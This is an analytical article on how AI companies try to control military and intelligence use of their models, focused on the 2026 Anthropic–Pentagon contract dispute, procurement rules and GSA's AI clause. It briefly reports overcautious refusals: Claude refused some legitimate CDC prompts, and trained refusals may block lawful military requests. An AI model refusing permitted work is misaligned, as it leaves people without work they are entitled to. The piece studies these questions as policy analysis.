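# How much control AI companies keep over military and intelligence use of their systems

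## How militaries buy AI and where a vendor can keep a say

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy much of their artificial intelligence from companies that built it for civilian customers. Some of these companies try to keep a say over how the buyer uses it by writing restrictions into the contract, building limits into the system, or warning that they will stop supplying it. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) publicly broke with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because the company would not permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

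A vendor is the company that develops or supplies an AI system, and the end use is what the customer does with it. The same product can have different end uses. For example, a customer that buys a model for summarising documents may use it on supply manuals or on the intercepted messages of its own citizens.

The question of vendor control hardly arises with a missile, because the government usually pays for its development, it does one thing, and the manufacturer has no part in firing it after delivery. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) describes AI as a technology that commercial industry mostly pays for and advances for civilian purposes. The same language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to read and write it, can draft a leave request and help rank targets. Developers keep replacing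 their models with newer ones. The seller also often runs the model on its own computers while the customer sends requests, so the seller is involved in every use. Aircraft makers also ship new software and send engineers to air bases, so the difference from weapons is one of degree, and it shrinks fast once the military runs a copy of the model by itself.

### Where a vendor can act

A vendor's first chance to shape end use is its choice of customers. In its June 2024 announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic offered looser terms to "carefully selected government agencies", allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. A vendor can turn a buyer away without the buyer's cooperation. But this control is imprecise when the buyer is a defence ministry that does thousands of different things, most of them routine, and the vendor has to decide before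 it knows which of them the system will serve.

The contract comes next, and it binds the customer to the vendor's usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may not do with the system. The press and the companies often call these prohibited uses "red lines." Unlike software, a contract can define a use by its purpose, but it can't stop that use by itself. In its August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy covering Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

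The other ways a vendor can influence a system while the customer is using it are deployment controls, the technical and staffing measures that shape use in practice. Training is the most portable of these, because a model trained to refuse certain requests keeps that training on whatever computer runs it. But trained refusals are imprecise and can block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A model can also fulfill requests it should refuse, because its response depends on the text it is given, and a request to sort intercepted messages reads much the same whether the senders live abroad or in the United States.

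Filters and monitors run outside the model. A classifier, typically a smaller program that scores requests or answers, can block a request immediately, and staff can search logs for patterns that no single request would reveal. How useful these tools are to the vendor depends on who can see the results. On the commercial Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, a monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot interrupt anything.

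That difference depends on who hosts the model. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can change a filter overnight or close an account. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it kept this control in the Pentagon deal it announced in February 2026. By its account, which Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) examines, the models run only in the cloud and the company has "full discretion" over its safety systems. A vendor that hands over a copy of its model gives up most of this control, and one that publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives it up permanently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is in place on Pentagon systems.

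Updates give a vendor only limited influence over a model it has already delivered. Anthropic doesn't patch a Claude model as a software firm would patch a word processor. It trains a new model to replace the old one, and the cloud companies and the Pentagon test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations. The vendor still chooses how to train the next model and whether to offer it.

Some vendors also place their own staff with the customer. OpenAI says that employees with security clearances will take part in its Pentagon deployment. Such employees may notice uses that don't appear in any logs the company receives. They can advise and object, but their power to stop anything depends on the contract, and they cannot legally describe classified work to colleagues without clearance.

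Finally, the vendor can withdraw. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that this is a poor substitute for control, because ending a contract takes away the whole technology, including permitted uses, and by then the use in question has already happened. Withdrawal may also fail. She cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

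### From the vendor to the user

How many of these controls a vendor keeps depends a good deal on how the system reaches its user. In a direct sale, the vendor signs a contract with the military. It knows its customer, can negotiate over particular uses, and can bring its own claim if the contract is breached. But it may still be unable to see how the model is used if the customer runs it on a classified network, which is a government network for secret work that is cut off from the public internet.

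Many sales pass through a cloud company instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate data centres that the government has already approved for sensitive work, and a young AI company can start selling to the government sooner by renting space there. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models, for example, had approval for the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon contract, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Google is unusual in owning both the models and the cloud.

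Everyone else now gets the vendor's model through a cloud company. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud, customers still accepted the usage policy, but Anthropic learned only how much they used the service, not what they asked it. A customer that served others in turn had to make "reasonable efforts" to hold them to the policy, which is a weaker commitment than promising that they would comply.

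The third route is through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into the system the military uses. One example, the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, was central to much of the later dispute. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in drone video automatically. Google left that project after its employees protested in 2018. The system now combines satellite images, intercepted communications, radar and other feeds in a single view. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, combined 179 data sources in 2024. Boxes on a map mark possible targets and places that forces must not strike. Operators approve or reject each target, put the approved ones in order, and can send their decision directly to a weapon system.

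Language models later became components of Maven. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets through Maven during the 2026 campaign against Iran.

Anthropic was several steps removed from that end use. It trained the model and supplied it to Palantir, which built it into its own product alongside other companies' models and sold the product to the Pentagon. An officer then used Palantir's product with data that Anthropic never held, and did not have to read anything Anthropic wrote. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the usage policy as one to which the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed, so the promise to follow it came from those partners rather than the officer. If an officer broke the policy, Anthropic's most direct complaint would be against its own business partner.

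A cloud sale can leave the contract between vendor and customer intact while removing the vendor's access to the machines that run the model. Selling through an integrator can remove both the direct contract and the access. Tillipman adds that when an integrator is involved, the rights and restrictions may be spread across several contracts, so the developer's own agreement with the government may not settle how the military uses the model in the field.

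### How a usage policy comes to bind the government

A company's own rules can bind a military because American agencies buy most of their AI as ordinary commercial software. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software*, the general purchasing rule as it stood in March 2026, an agency takes such software on the licence the seller customarily gives the public, provided the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The government gets only the rights specified in the licence and generally cannot obtain more unless the seller agrees. The Pentagon's supplement to the regulation, DFARS, sets nearly the same rule in *227.7202-1 Policy*.

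An agency that accepts a vendor's standard licence terms also agrees to follow its usage policy, even if nobody in government wanted the policy, because the terms require every customer to follow it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal buyers, who order through the reseller Carahsoft, work this way. The customer may use Claude only in compliance with the usage policy and must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its use. An agency that wants wider rights has to negotiate a written addendum. The terms also constrain Anthropic, because a revised policy generally does not apply to an agency until its current order ends.

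The condition about the government's needs matters because an agency doesn't have to buy software whose licence bars a use it wants. It can't override the licence, but it can buy elsewhere or bargain for wider rights, which Washington Technology notes often cost extra. Bargaining is often more trouble than it is worth. When AI arrives as an upgrade to an existing office-software agreement, as Microsoft Copilot does, the agency would have to reopen the entire agreement to change the AI terms. A fully negotiated procurement gives the agency more room to bargain, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for technology that changes this quickly.

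If an agency breaks the policy and Anthropic finds out, the Anthropic terms let the company suspend or end access immediately, on notice, but only as far as the law permits. That law includes the Contract Disputes Act, which governs disputes over federal contracts. Another clause sends any claim of breach through that Act. It also requires Anthropic to keep performing until the claim is finally resolved and to comply with the decision of the contracting officer, who is a government official rather than a neutral judge. It is unclear how much of the right to cut off access survives this duty to keep performing, but probably not much if the agency contests the breach. Damages ordinarily cannot exceed what the reseller paid Anthropic for that customer's use over the previous twelve months. This is fairly typical of federal contracting as Tillipman describes it, where the contractor keeps working,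 seeks relief afterwards, and usually gets money if it gets anything.

The Pentagon's best-known AI deals are instead "other transactions", which are agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, available for research, prototypes and some production. Bowne, who surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, recommends this form because the firms prefer contracts that they can negotiate and adjust as the work proceeds. But no rule includes the vendor's customary licence by default, and the Contract Disputes Act does not apply. A usage policy binds only if the parties write it into the agreement, and the remedies for a breach are those the agreement provides.

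The Pentagon used such agreements for the awards it announced on 14 July 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop "agentic" workflows for both combat and office work, with a ceiling of $200 million for each company. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps by itself. OpenAI's agreement dated from June. The other three appear in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which lists xAI as AIQ Phase LLC.

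The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to each deal at signing, about a hundredth of the ceiling that press reports usually gave as the deal's size. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, still listed OpenAI's total as roughly $2 million in March 2026, after an extension to June 2027. The official notices give the value, the place of work and an expected end date, but no terms of use. OpenAI, however, announced that every use under its agreement had to be consistent with its usage policies.

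In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an any-lawful-use term within 180 days. The term lets the government use the system for any purpose the law allows. A vendor that accepts it without exceptions can't rely on the contract to bar a lawful use, even one that its usage policy prohibits for other customers.

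## Keeping a few prohibited uses in the contract: Anthropic's position

Anthropic would accept that term only with two exceptions, and it was willing to sell Claude to the Pentagon for nearly everything else. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in February 2026 that Anthropic had been the "most lean forward" AI company in working with the American military, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026). Anthropic believes a vendor can serve a military widely and still specify in writing, in advance, a few uses it will not permit.

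Anthropic has never offered a model without a usage policy, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its two lawsuits against the Pentagon. For national-security customers, it wrote an addendum that relaxed the ordinary rules. By January 2026, the version for Pentagon work permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into or damaging an adversary's computers. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to work with classified material, which its commercial models may refuse to handle. But every version of the policy for Pentagon work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

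The Pentagon worked under these terms for more than a year. Anthropic says that the Pentagon raised no objection when it began using Claude Gov, and that it then expanded its use. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both prohibitions were in force. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

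This is the best evidence that a short list of prohibited uses hinders a military very little, but it is weaker than it looks because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon does with Claude. Amodei could say that nobody had complained to him, but he could not say whether officers followed the policy or had ever wanted to do something it prohibited.

### The negotiation, autumn 2025 to 26 February 2026

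The disagreement began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon started to discuss a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Pentagon said that Anthropic must first remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

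Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes as a substantive exchange. On 15 January, a few days after Hegseth had made the any-lawful-use term a rule for all AI contracts, Amodei set out his proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" (Constantin, *Anthropic*, 2026). On 15 February, Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings, writing that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" because of the back and forth over legal language (Internal Tech Emails,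 *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

An incident outside the talks made them harder. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used its AI in the raid, according to Michael, whose account Fortune (2026) reported. The court record appears to describe the same episode, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive spoke to a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Michael took this as a supplier questioning a military action. The court found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

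On 24 February, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth in Washington. According to Heck, whose account nobody disputes, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

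The Pentagon sent new contract language the night before Anthropic replied. Fortune (2026) reported that a company spokesperson said the language made "virtually no progress" and came with legalese that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will". Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand, as quoted by PC Gamer. Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" in response.

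Amodei had repeatedly offered in the emails to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and he did not threaten to cut it off. The statement promised to keep the models available on Anthropic's proposed terms "for as long as required", Collins reported for TechRadar. The government imposed its sanctions the next day.

### What the maker knows about its model

Anthropic's case for the ban on autonomous warfare starts from its experience of training and testing Claude. A language model can give an answer that its developers did not intend, or repeat a mistaken judgement from its training data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that these risks grow when a model acts with little or no human supervision. Someone who reads a faulty summary from Claude may notice the error, but nobody checks the decision of a weapon that selects targets and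 fires by itself, and a mistake may kill American troops or civilians. Amodei said in remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast that today's systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for such weapons and have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved.

The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to hesitate. It is less clearly a reason to give Anthropic a contractual right to forbid the use, because a vendor can warn the customer about what it knows and leave the decision to them. The Pentagon and the cloud companies also have evidence from their own tests of each new model, which Anthropic neither runs nor supervises. And the Pentagon knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as how the rest of the weapon works and how often a tired soldier would make the same mistake.

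A prohibition adds protection against a customer who hears the warning and goes ahead anyway, perhaps because a war is going badly. That protection is worth having if one thinks the military will underestimate the risk. But Anthropic's test results don't make it an expert on how much risk to accept in a war.

This argument is technical, and most of it would stop applying as models improve. Amodei accepts this. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, he said that fully autonomous weapons may at some point be needed to defend democracy. The first prohibition is therefore provisional, and if it stays in the contract until the vendor agrees to lift it, the vendor decides when the model is good enough. Amodei has also raised a question of oversight, which better accuracy would not settle, because someone must still be answerable for what the weapons aim at.

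### Surveillance that existing law did not foresee

The reasoning behind the second prohibition is different. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations from commercial sources without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, and an agency that bought millions of them used to need a great many analysts to interpret them. That labour was the practical obstacle to surveilling most Americans. A model that reads quickly and cheaply removes the obstacle, because it can combine the scattered records into a profile of each person in the data.

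In the interview that Versolexis transcribed, Amodei says such analysis "isn't illegal" and was never useful before AI. If he is right, a contract that allows any lawful use permits the analysis that worries him, and a promise to obey the law does not prevent it. This makes the surveillance argument stronger than the usual complaint that a government might break its own rules, because the argument does not depend on anyone at the Pentagon acting in bad faith.

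Part of Anthropic's case here is still about reliability. Amodei's side argued in the negotiations that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", and a better model might not do that. But the main argument gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model assembles a fuller picture of a person. Only a new law covering the same uses would remove the need for the prohibition.

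The weak step in Anthropic's argument is the inference that a gap in the law gives a company the right to fill it. Congress knows that agencies buy this data, and the practice has continued despite objections from members of both parties. Amodei reads this as Congress falling behind, but it could also mean that Congress has considered the matter and not acted. A prohibition in one vendor's contract also protects nobody from an agency that uses another vendor's model. Still, Anthropic's claim is modest. The company says only that the Pentagon may not use Claude to analyse the data, not that it may not analyse the data at all.

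### A seller's right to decline terms

That modest claim does not depend on any view about weapons or surveillance. A buyer and a seller must both agree to a contract, and either may walk away. Federal purchasing rules for commercial software already rest on that assumption. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon may choose its contractors as it likes, and that if they cannot agree on terms, "then they should not work together." The company has also said that removing the two limits would betray its founding purpose, but this argument does not require so strong a reason.

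This argument does not depend on technical limitations, so better models would not weaken it. It also has the widest appeal of the three, since even someone who thinks both prohibitions are foolish can accept it. For the same reason, it does not support these two prohibitions in particular, and would equally protect a vendor with an arbitrary rule, such as barring the Navy from using its model on Sundays. The argument justifies Anthropic in declining the contract, but does not entitle the company to keep the Pentagon's business while declining.

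A seller's freedom to decline is also less simple once the buyer depends on the product. An army that has built Claude into its targeting software can't change supplier quickly, so a vendor that demands stricter terms at that point has leverage over it. But in this case the Pentagon asked for the new terms, and Amodei's offer to help with the move largely addressed this worry. In September 2026, about seven months after the break, the Pentagon's technology chief said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

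### Whether officers could apply the terms in combat

Michael objected on practical grounds that no one could write the exceptions down in advance. He told Pirate Wires that he couldn't "know every exception" for a department of three million people, or predict the future. He said that when he put one scenario after another to Anthropic, the company answered that it should decide cases outside its terms itself, or that "maybe" there could be an exception.

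Missile defence became the contested example. An incoming missile may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot, so a defence system may have to choose targets and fire by itself. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* traces part of the bad feeling to a conversation about this months before the February meeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides gave conflicting accounts of a discussion about a hypothetical nuclear attack. Michael told the California court that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to a prohibited use. Anthropic says that every version of its proposed language allowed missile defence, and that it never asked for a role in approving operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over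 operations beyond the usage policy itself.

Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic may have written missile defence into its drafts and also suggested a phone call for cases nobody had thought of. The company would see considering exceptions as more generous than a flat ban, but a commander would have to call a supplier in San Francisco during an attack, and Michael was right to find that unworkable.

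The objection is weaker against the prohibitions themselves. If Anthropic can't enforce a policy technically, an ambiguous clause in it could not delay an interceptor, and lawyers would argue later over what the clause meant. A contract could also list missile defence as permitted and let the government decide urgent cases, with the vendor free to dispute them afterwards. Michael made such a contract harder to draft because, as Constantin reported, in the emails he rejected the distinction between defensive and offensive uses.

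Any wording of these prohibitions would leave some vagueness. Amodei has described fully autonomous weapons as ones that fire "without any human involvement", and distinguished them from the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. That definition is fairly clear because it is narrow. It would not cover a weapon whose targets are picked by a machine and approved by an officer at a rate of one every few seconds, since the officer is involved. "Mass surveillance" is harder to define, because the term doesn't specify how many people must be watched, and the collection of foreign intelligence also picks up Americans who talk to foreigners.

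But "lawful" needs interpretation too, and under the Pentagon's preferred term, its own lawyers would interpret it. Anthropic complained that the last draft would let the Pentagon set the safeguards aside at will, which is Michael's complaint with the parties reversed. Each side could accept some ambiguity as long as the other side didn't get to resolve it. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing a person familiar with the talks, reported that Michael argued the government should have the final say.

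### Where a supplier that helps with targeting would stop

Critics of military AI object that the same short list prohibits too little. They argue that a company that lets its model help choose targets has already given up the principle it claims to defend. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain, which show close ties between the military and Anthropic as well as its rivals. Overton (2026), in *Anthropic's prospectus*, notes that the company admits in a document prepared for investors that AI safeguards and human oversight have limits, and finds the implications for war troubling.

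If Claude is too unreliable to fire a weapon, it is fair to ask why it is reliable enough to propose targets, as it reportedly did during the campaign against Iran. In June 2026, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. He said that if it had, that use would not have violated the company's red lines.

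Anthropic can answer that a person reviews the proposed target and can reject it before a weapon is fired. The prohibition applies when no such person remains. That is a principled place to draw the line, and it follows from the reliability argument, but its value depends on how well the person checks. If an officer approves targets faster than anyone could examine them, the model's mistakes get through much as they would in an autonomous weapon, and the same argument would count against using Claude there. The prohibition, as Amodei describes it, doesn't cover that case, and Anthropic could not tell from outside how often it arises.

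The surveillance limit covers only Americans, while the policy permits the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's concern about what AI can assemble from scattered records applies equally to people in other countries. The distinction rests on a political claim that a government able to watch all its own citizens can use what it learns against the people who are supposed to be able to vote it out. Someone can reasonably hold that view, but it has nothing to do with how Claude works.

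Critics may also expect a vendor that has accepted this much to accept the rest when a large customer insists. They have some evidence for this, since Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions once the Pentagon asked. But it then refused to give up the last two, even though it risked losing its Pentagon business.

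## Leaving every lawful use to the government: the Pentagon's position

The Pentagon objected more to a supplier setting any prohibitions than to the content of Anthropic's last two. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but refused, in the same meeting, to give it a veto. In his view, the law limits what the military may do, the President and his appointees decide what it does within those limits, and its suppliers get no further say.

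### What the January memorandum orders

Hegseth had already made this a purchasing rule in a six-page strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day. Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it). He wanted new models in military use within 30 days of public release, and he called for a monthly board with power to waive any requirement not set by statute.

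Hegseth addressed suppliers' restrictions in two sentences near the end. The first required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The second gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to make "any lawful use" a standard term of "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

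The wording is broad. "Any" contract most naturally includes existing contracts as well as new ones, and "through which" seems to cover integrators such as Palantir, from which the Pentagon buys access to other companies' models. Hegseth made no exceptions, supplied no template clause, and did not say who decides whether a use is lawful. Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a stricter one for machines.

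The term takes effect only when a vendor signs, because the department can't use an internal memorandum to change a licence it has already agreed with that vendor.

### Who answers for a war

An elected government can lose office over a war, and Congress can summon the defence secretary or cut off funding. The public has no comparable power over Amodei. On this basis, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that officials who answer to the American people, not "profit-seeking corporations", should set the terms of war. Thayer is an attorney at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's case before the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Thayer, the brief argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials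 accountable to the President and the public.

This argument applies even if the government is no wiser than the company and Anthropic is right about both of its prohibitions. Another vendor could claim the same right and forbid the use of its model in defending a particular ally. Voters who disagreed, who might include supporters of Anthropic's prohibitions, would have no way to reverse that decision.

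Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He and Anthropic therefore agree that the company may refuse to supply the military, but disagree about whether it may restrict lawful uses while it remains a supplier.

"Veto" is a strong word for a contract term, though. Officials who answered to an elected president accepted Anthropic's terms and worked under them for more than a year. A limit that a government agrees to, as in a lease, is also the government's own decision. Officials who think a limit is too strict can refuse it, as Hegseth did.

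A better version of Thayer's point is that the officials who sign a contract in peacetime can't foresee what their successors will need in a war, and that a later secretary inherits a limit only the company can lift. This is a serious objection to depending on a contract the government can't get out of quickly, but a weaker objection to having limits at all.

### What a vendor's terms cost in the field

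An officer in combat can't stop to ask a supplier what a word in the contract means. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its policy, but that only partly resolves the problem, because officers are still supposed to follow the contract. An officer who doesn't know whether a request counts as "mass surveillance" has to find a lawyer or not use the tool. Cautious units would probably avoid some permitted uses as well.

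The law of armed conflict also contains many vague terms, and officers apply it every day. But the military trains lawyers in that law, and a superior can settle a doubt in minutes. When the vague term is a supplier's, the supplier has some say in what it means, and the supplier is outside the chain of command.

It is hard to say how much a vendor's terms hinder military operations in practice. The cases that Michael raised with Anthropic, such as missile defence, were scenarios, not operations that the terms had delayed. In an emergency, a refusal that the vendor has trained into the model is a more immediate danger than the terms, because it takes effect at once, even if the officer's lawyer considers the use lawful. An any-lawful-use term doesn't remove such a refusal, so somebody still has to retrain the model or use another one.

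The problem grows with the number of vendors. The Pentagon signed with four AI developers in the summer of 2025, and Hegseth's memorandum calls for giving three million people access to their models. If each developer defines surveillance or autonomy differently, a system that combines two models can do only what the stricter developer allows. An officer using a product like Maven may not know which company's model produced an answer.

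That is a good argument for uniform terms, but the Pentagon could make its terms just as uniform by writing one short list of prohibited uses into every contract. Any-lawful-use is the uniform term most favorable to the Pentagon as the buyer.

### Dependence without ill will

A supplier can also narrow a state's choices without meaning to, as Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They define decision sovereignty as a state's capacity to keep authoritative control over six parts of a decision that AI supports: which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets which task, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval.

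They then describe five ways a supplier can weaken that control. It can write restrictions into its terms or build them into the model. It can update the model, so that requests that used to work now fail or come back with different errors. It can suspend, reprice or delay access, and the possibility that it might do so improves its bargaining position. It can keep the system's workings secret, so that an officer can't work out why the system didn't answer. Finally, military staff can get so used to what a favoured model will and won't do that they plan around its limits without noticing.

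An any-lawful-use term deals with only part of this. It overrides the written restrictions and makes it harder for the vendor to justify suspending service over a lawful use. It doesn't keep the vendor from changing the model, provide access to the vendor's records, or change anyone's habits.

Wei and Shu propose making the models replaceable instead. The state would own the software around them, which would route each task, check the answer against the state's rules, send it to a person for approval and keep a log. Vendors' models would produce analysis in a common format, so the military could swap one for another or carry on in a reduced mode without any. Before buying, officials would ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

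Nobody has shown that this works in a real command post. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual, and their design is the public version of a method, the Energetic Paradigm, whose details they keep secret. Wei's listed affiliation is a college of plant protection at a Chinese university, so the proposal isn't based on inside knowledge of American procurement. But Hegseth wants something similar, and in his memorandum he tells programme managers to require modular systems, documented well enough for another company to connect its own components without the main contractor's help. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic, still unfinished after about seven months, suggests that replacement is possible but slow.

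If the military can easily swap models, it has less need for a contract term allowing every lawful use, because it can send a task that one vendor prohibits to another vendor's model. Dependence on one vendor is then a reason to buy modular systems, but only a weak reason to insist that every vendor accept the term. The term would still matter during the months before a swap is complete, or if all the capable vendors prohibited the same use.

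Hegseth's 30-day rule also fits badly with Wei and Shu's remedy, which is for a state to be able to keep an old version of a model and roll back a bad update. A military that must always have the newest model depends heavily on whichever company has just released one.

On autonomous weapons, Wei and Shu's position is surprisingly close to Anthropic's. In their design, a model's output can never trigger the use of force without an authorised person's approval. But the state would control that rule and could drop it without asking anyone.

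Palantir would benefit if models were interchangeable, because the lasting value would then lie in the software around them, which Palantir sells. But a military that rents this software from a contractor has moved its dependence from one company to another. Wei and Shu would have the state own the software. Hegseth's order on open interfaces would make such contractors replaceable too, if programme managers enforce it.

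### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates shared contracts mostly for civilian agencies, tried to apply the same principle outside the military. It published a draft clause on 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

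GSA's draft targeted the controls around the model, and Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) names filters and other guardrails that operate while the model runs. GSA did not ask vendors to retrain their models, so refusals that came from training could stay. The draft also let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the licence for a particular order. A vendor with enough bargaining power could have used such a revision to restore a ban on a particular use. Hegseth's memorandum doesn't provide for this.

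Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* links the draft directly to the Anthropic dispute, presenting the clause as the Pentagon's demand turned into a standard term for every AI vendor. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quickly objected, expressing "grave concerns" about the licence in its letter *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) describe similar criticism from industry in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

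GSA conceded a narrower licence in a second draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order, and could use only the model's commercially available features. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the change. Under that wording, a vendor could maintain a ban on a particular use by keeping that use out of the order's scope of work.

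The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and the government may suspend its use of a model at any time. The final text still overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Vendors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, so civilian buyers evidently value some of the limits vendors build in.

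Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). This doesn't put Palantir on Anthropic's side, because GSA had already dropped the any-lawful-purpose licence in the June draft. Palantir and other large technology companies objected to, among other things, that draft's treatment of open-source AI and its requirement that models be ideologically unbiased (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

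The dispute also affected Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies. Baker Botts notes that the government designated the company a supply-chain risk and removed it from GSA's main schedule of shared contracts. On 27 October, however, GSA expanded an agreement that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). GSA's retreat on the unlimited licence suggests that a government can buy AI without one when sellers object strongly enough. This is limited evidence about the Pentagon, because a civilian agency that runs into a restriction usually has more time to argue about it than the military does.

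### Limits on ordinary goods

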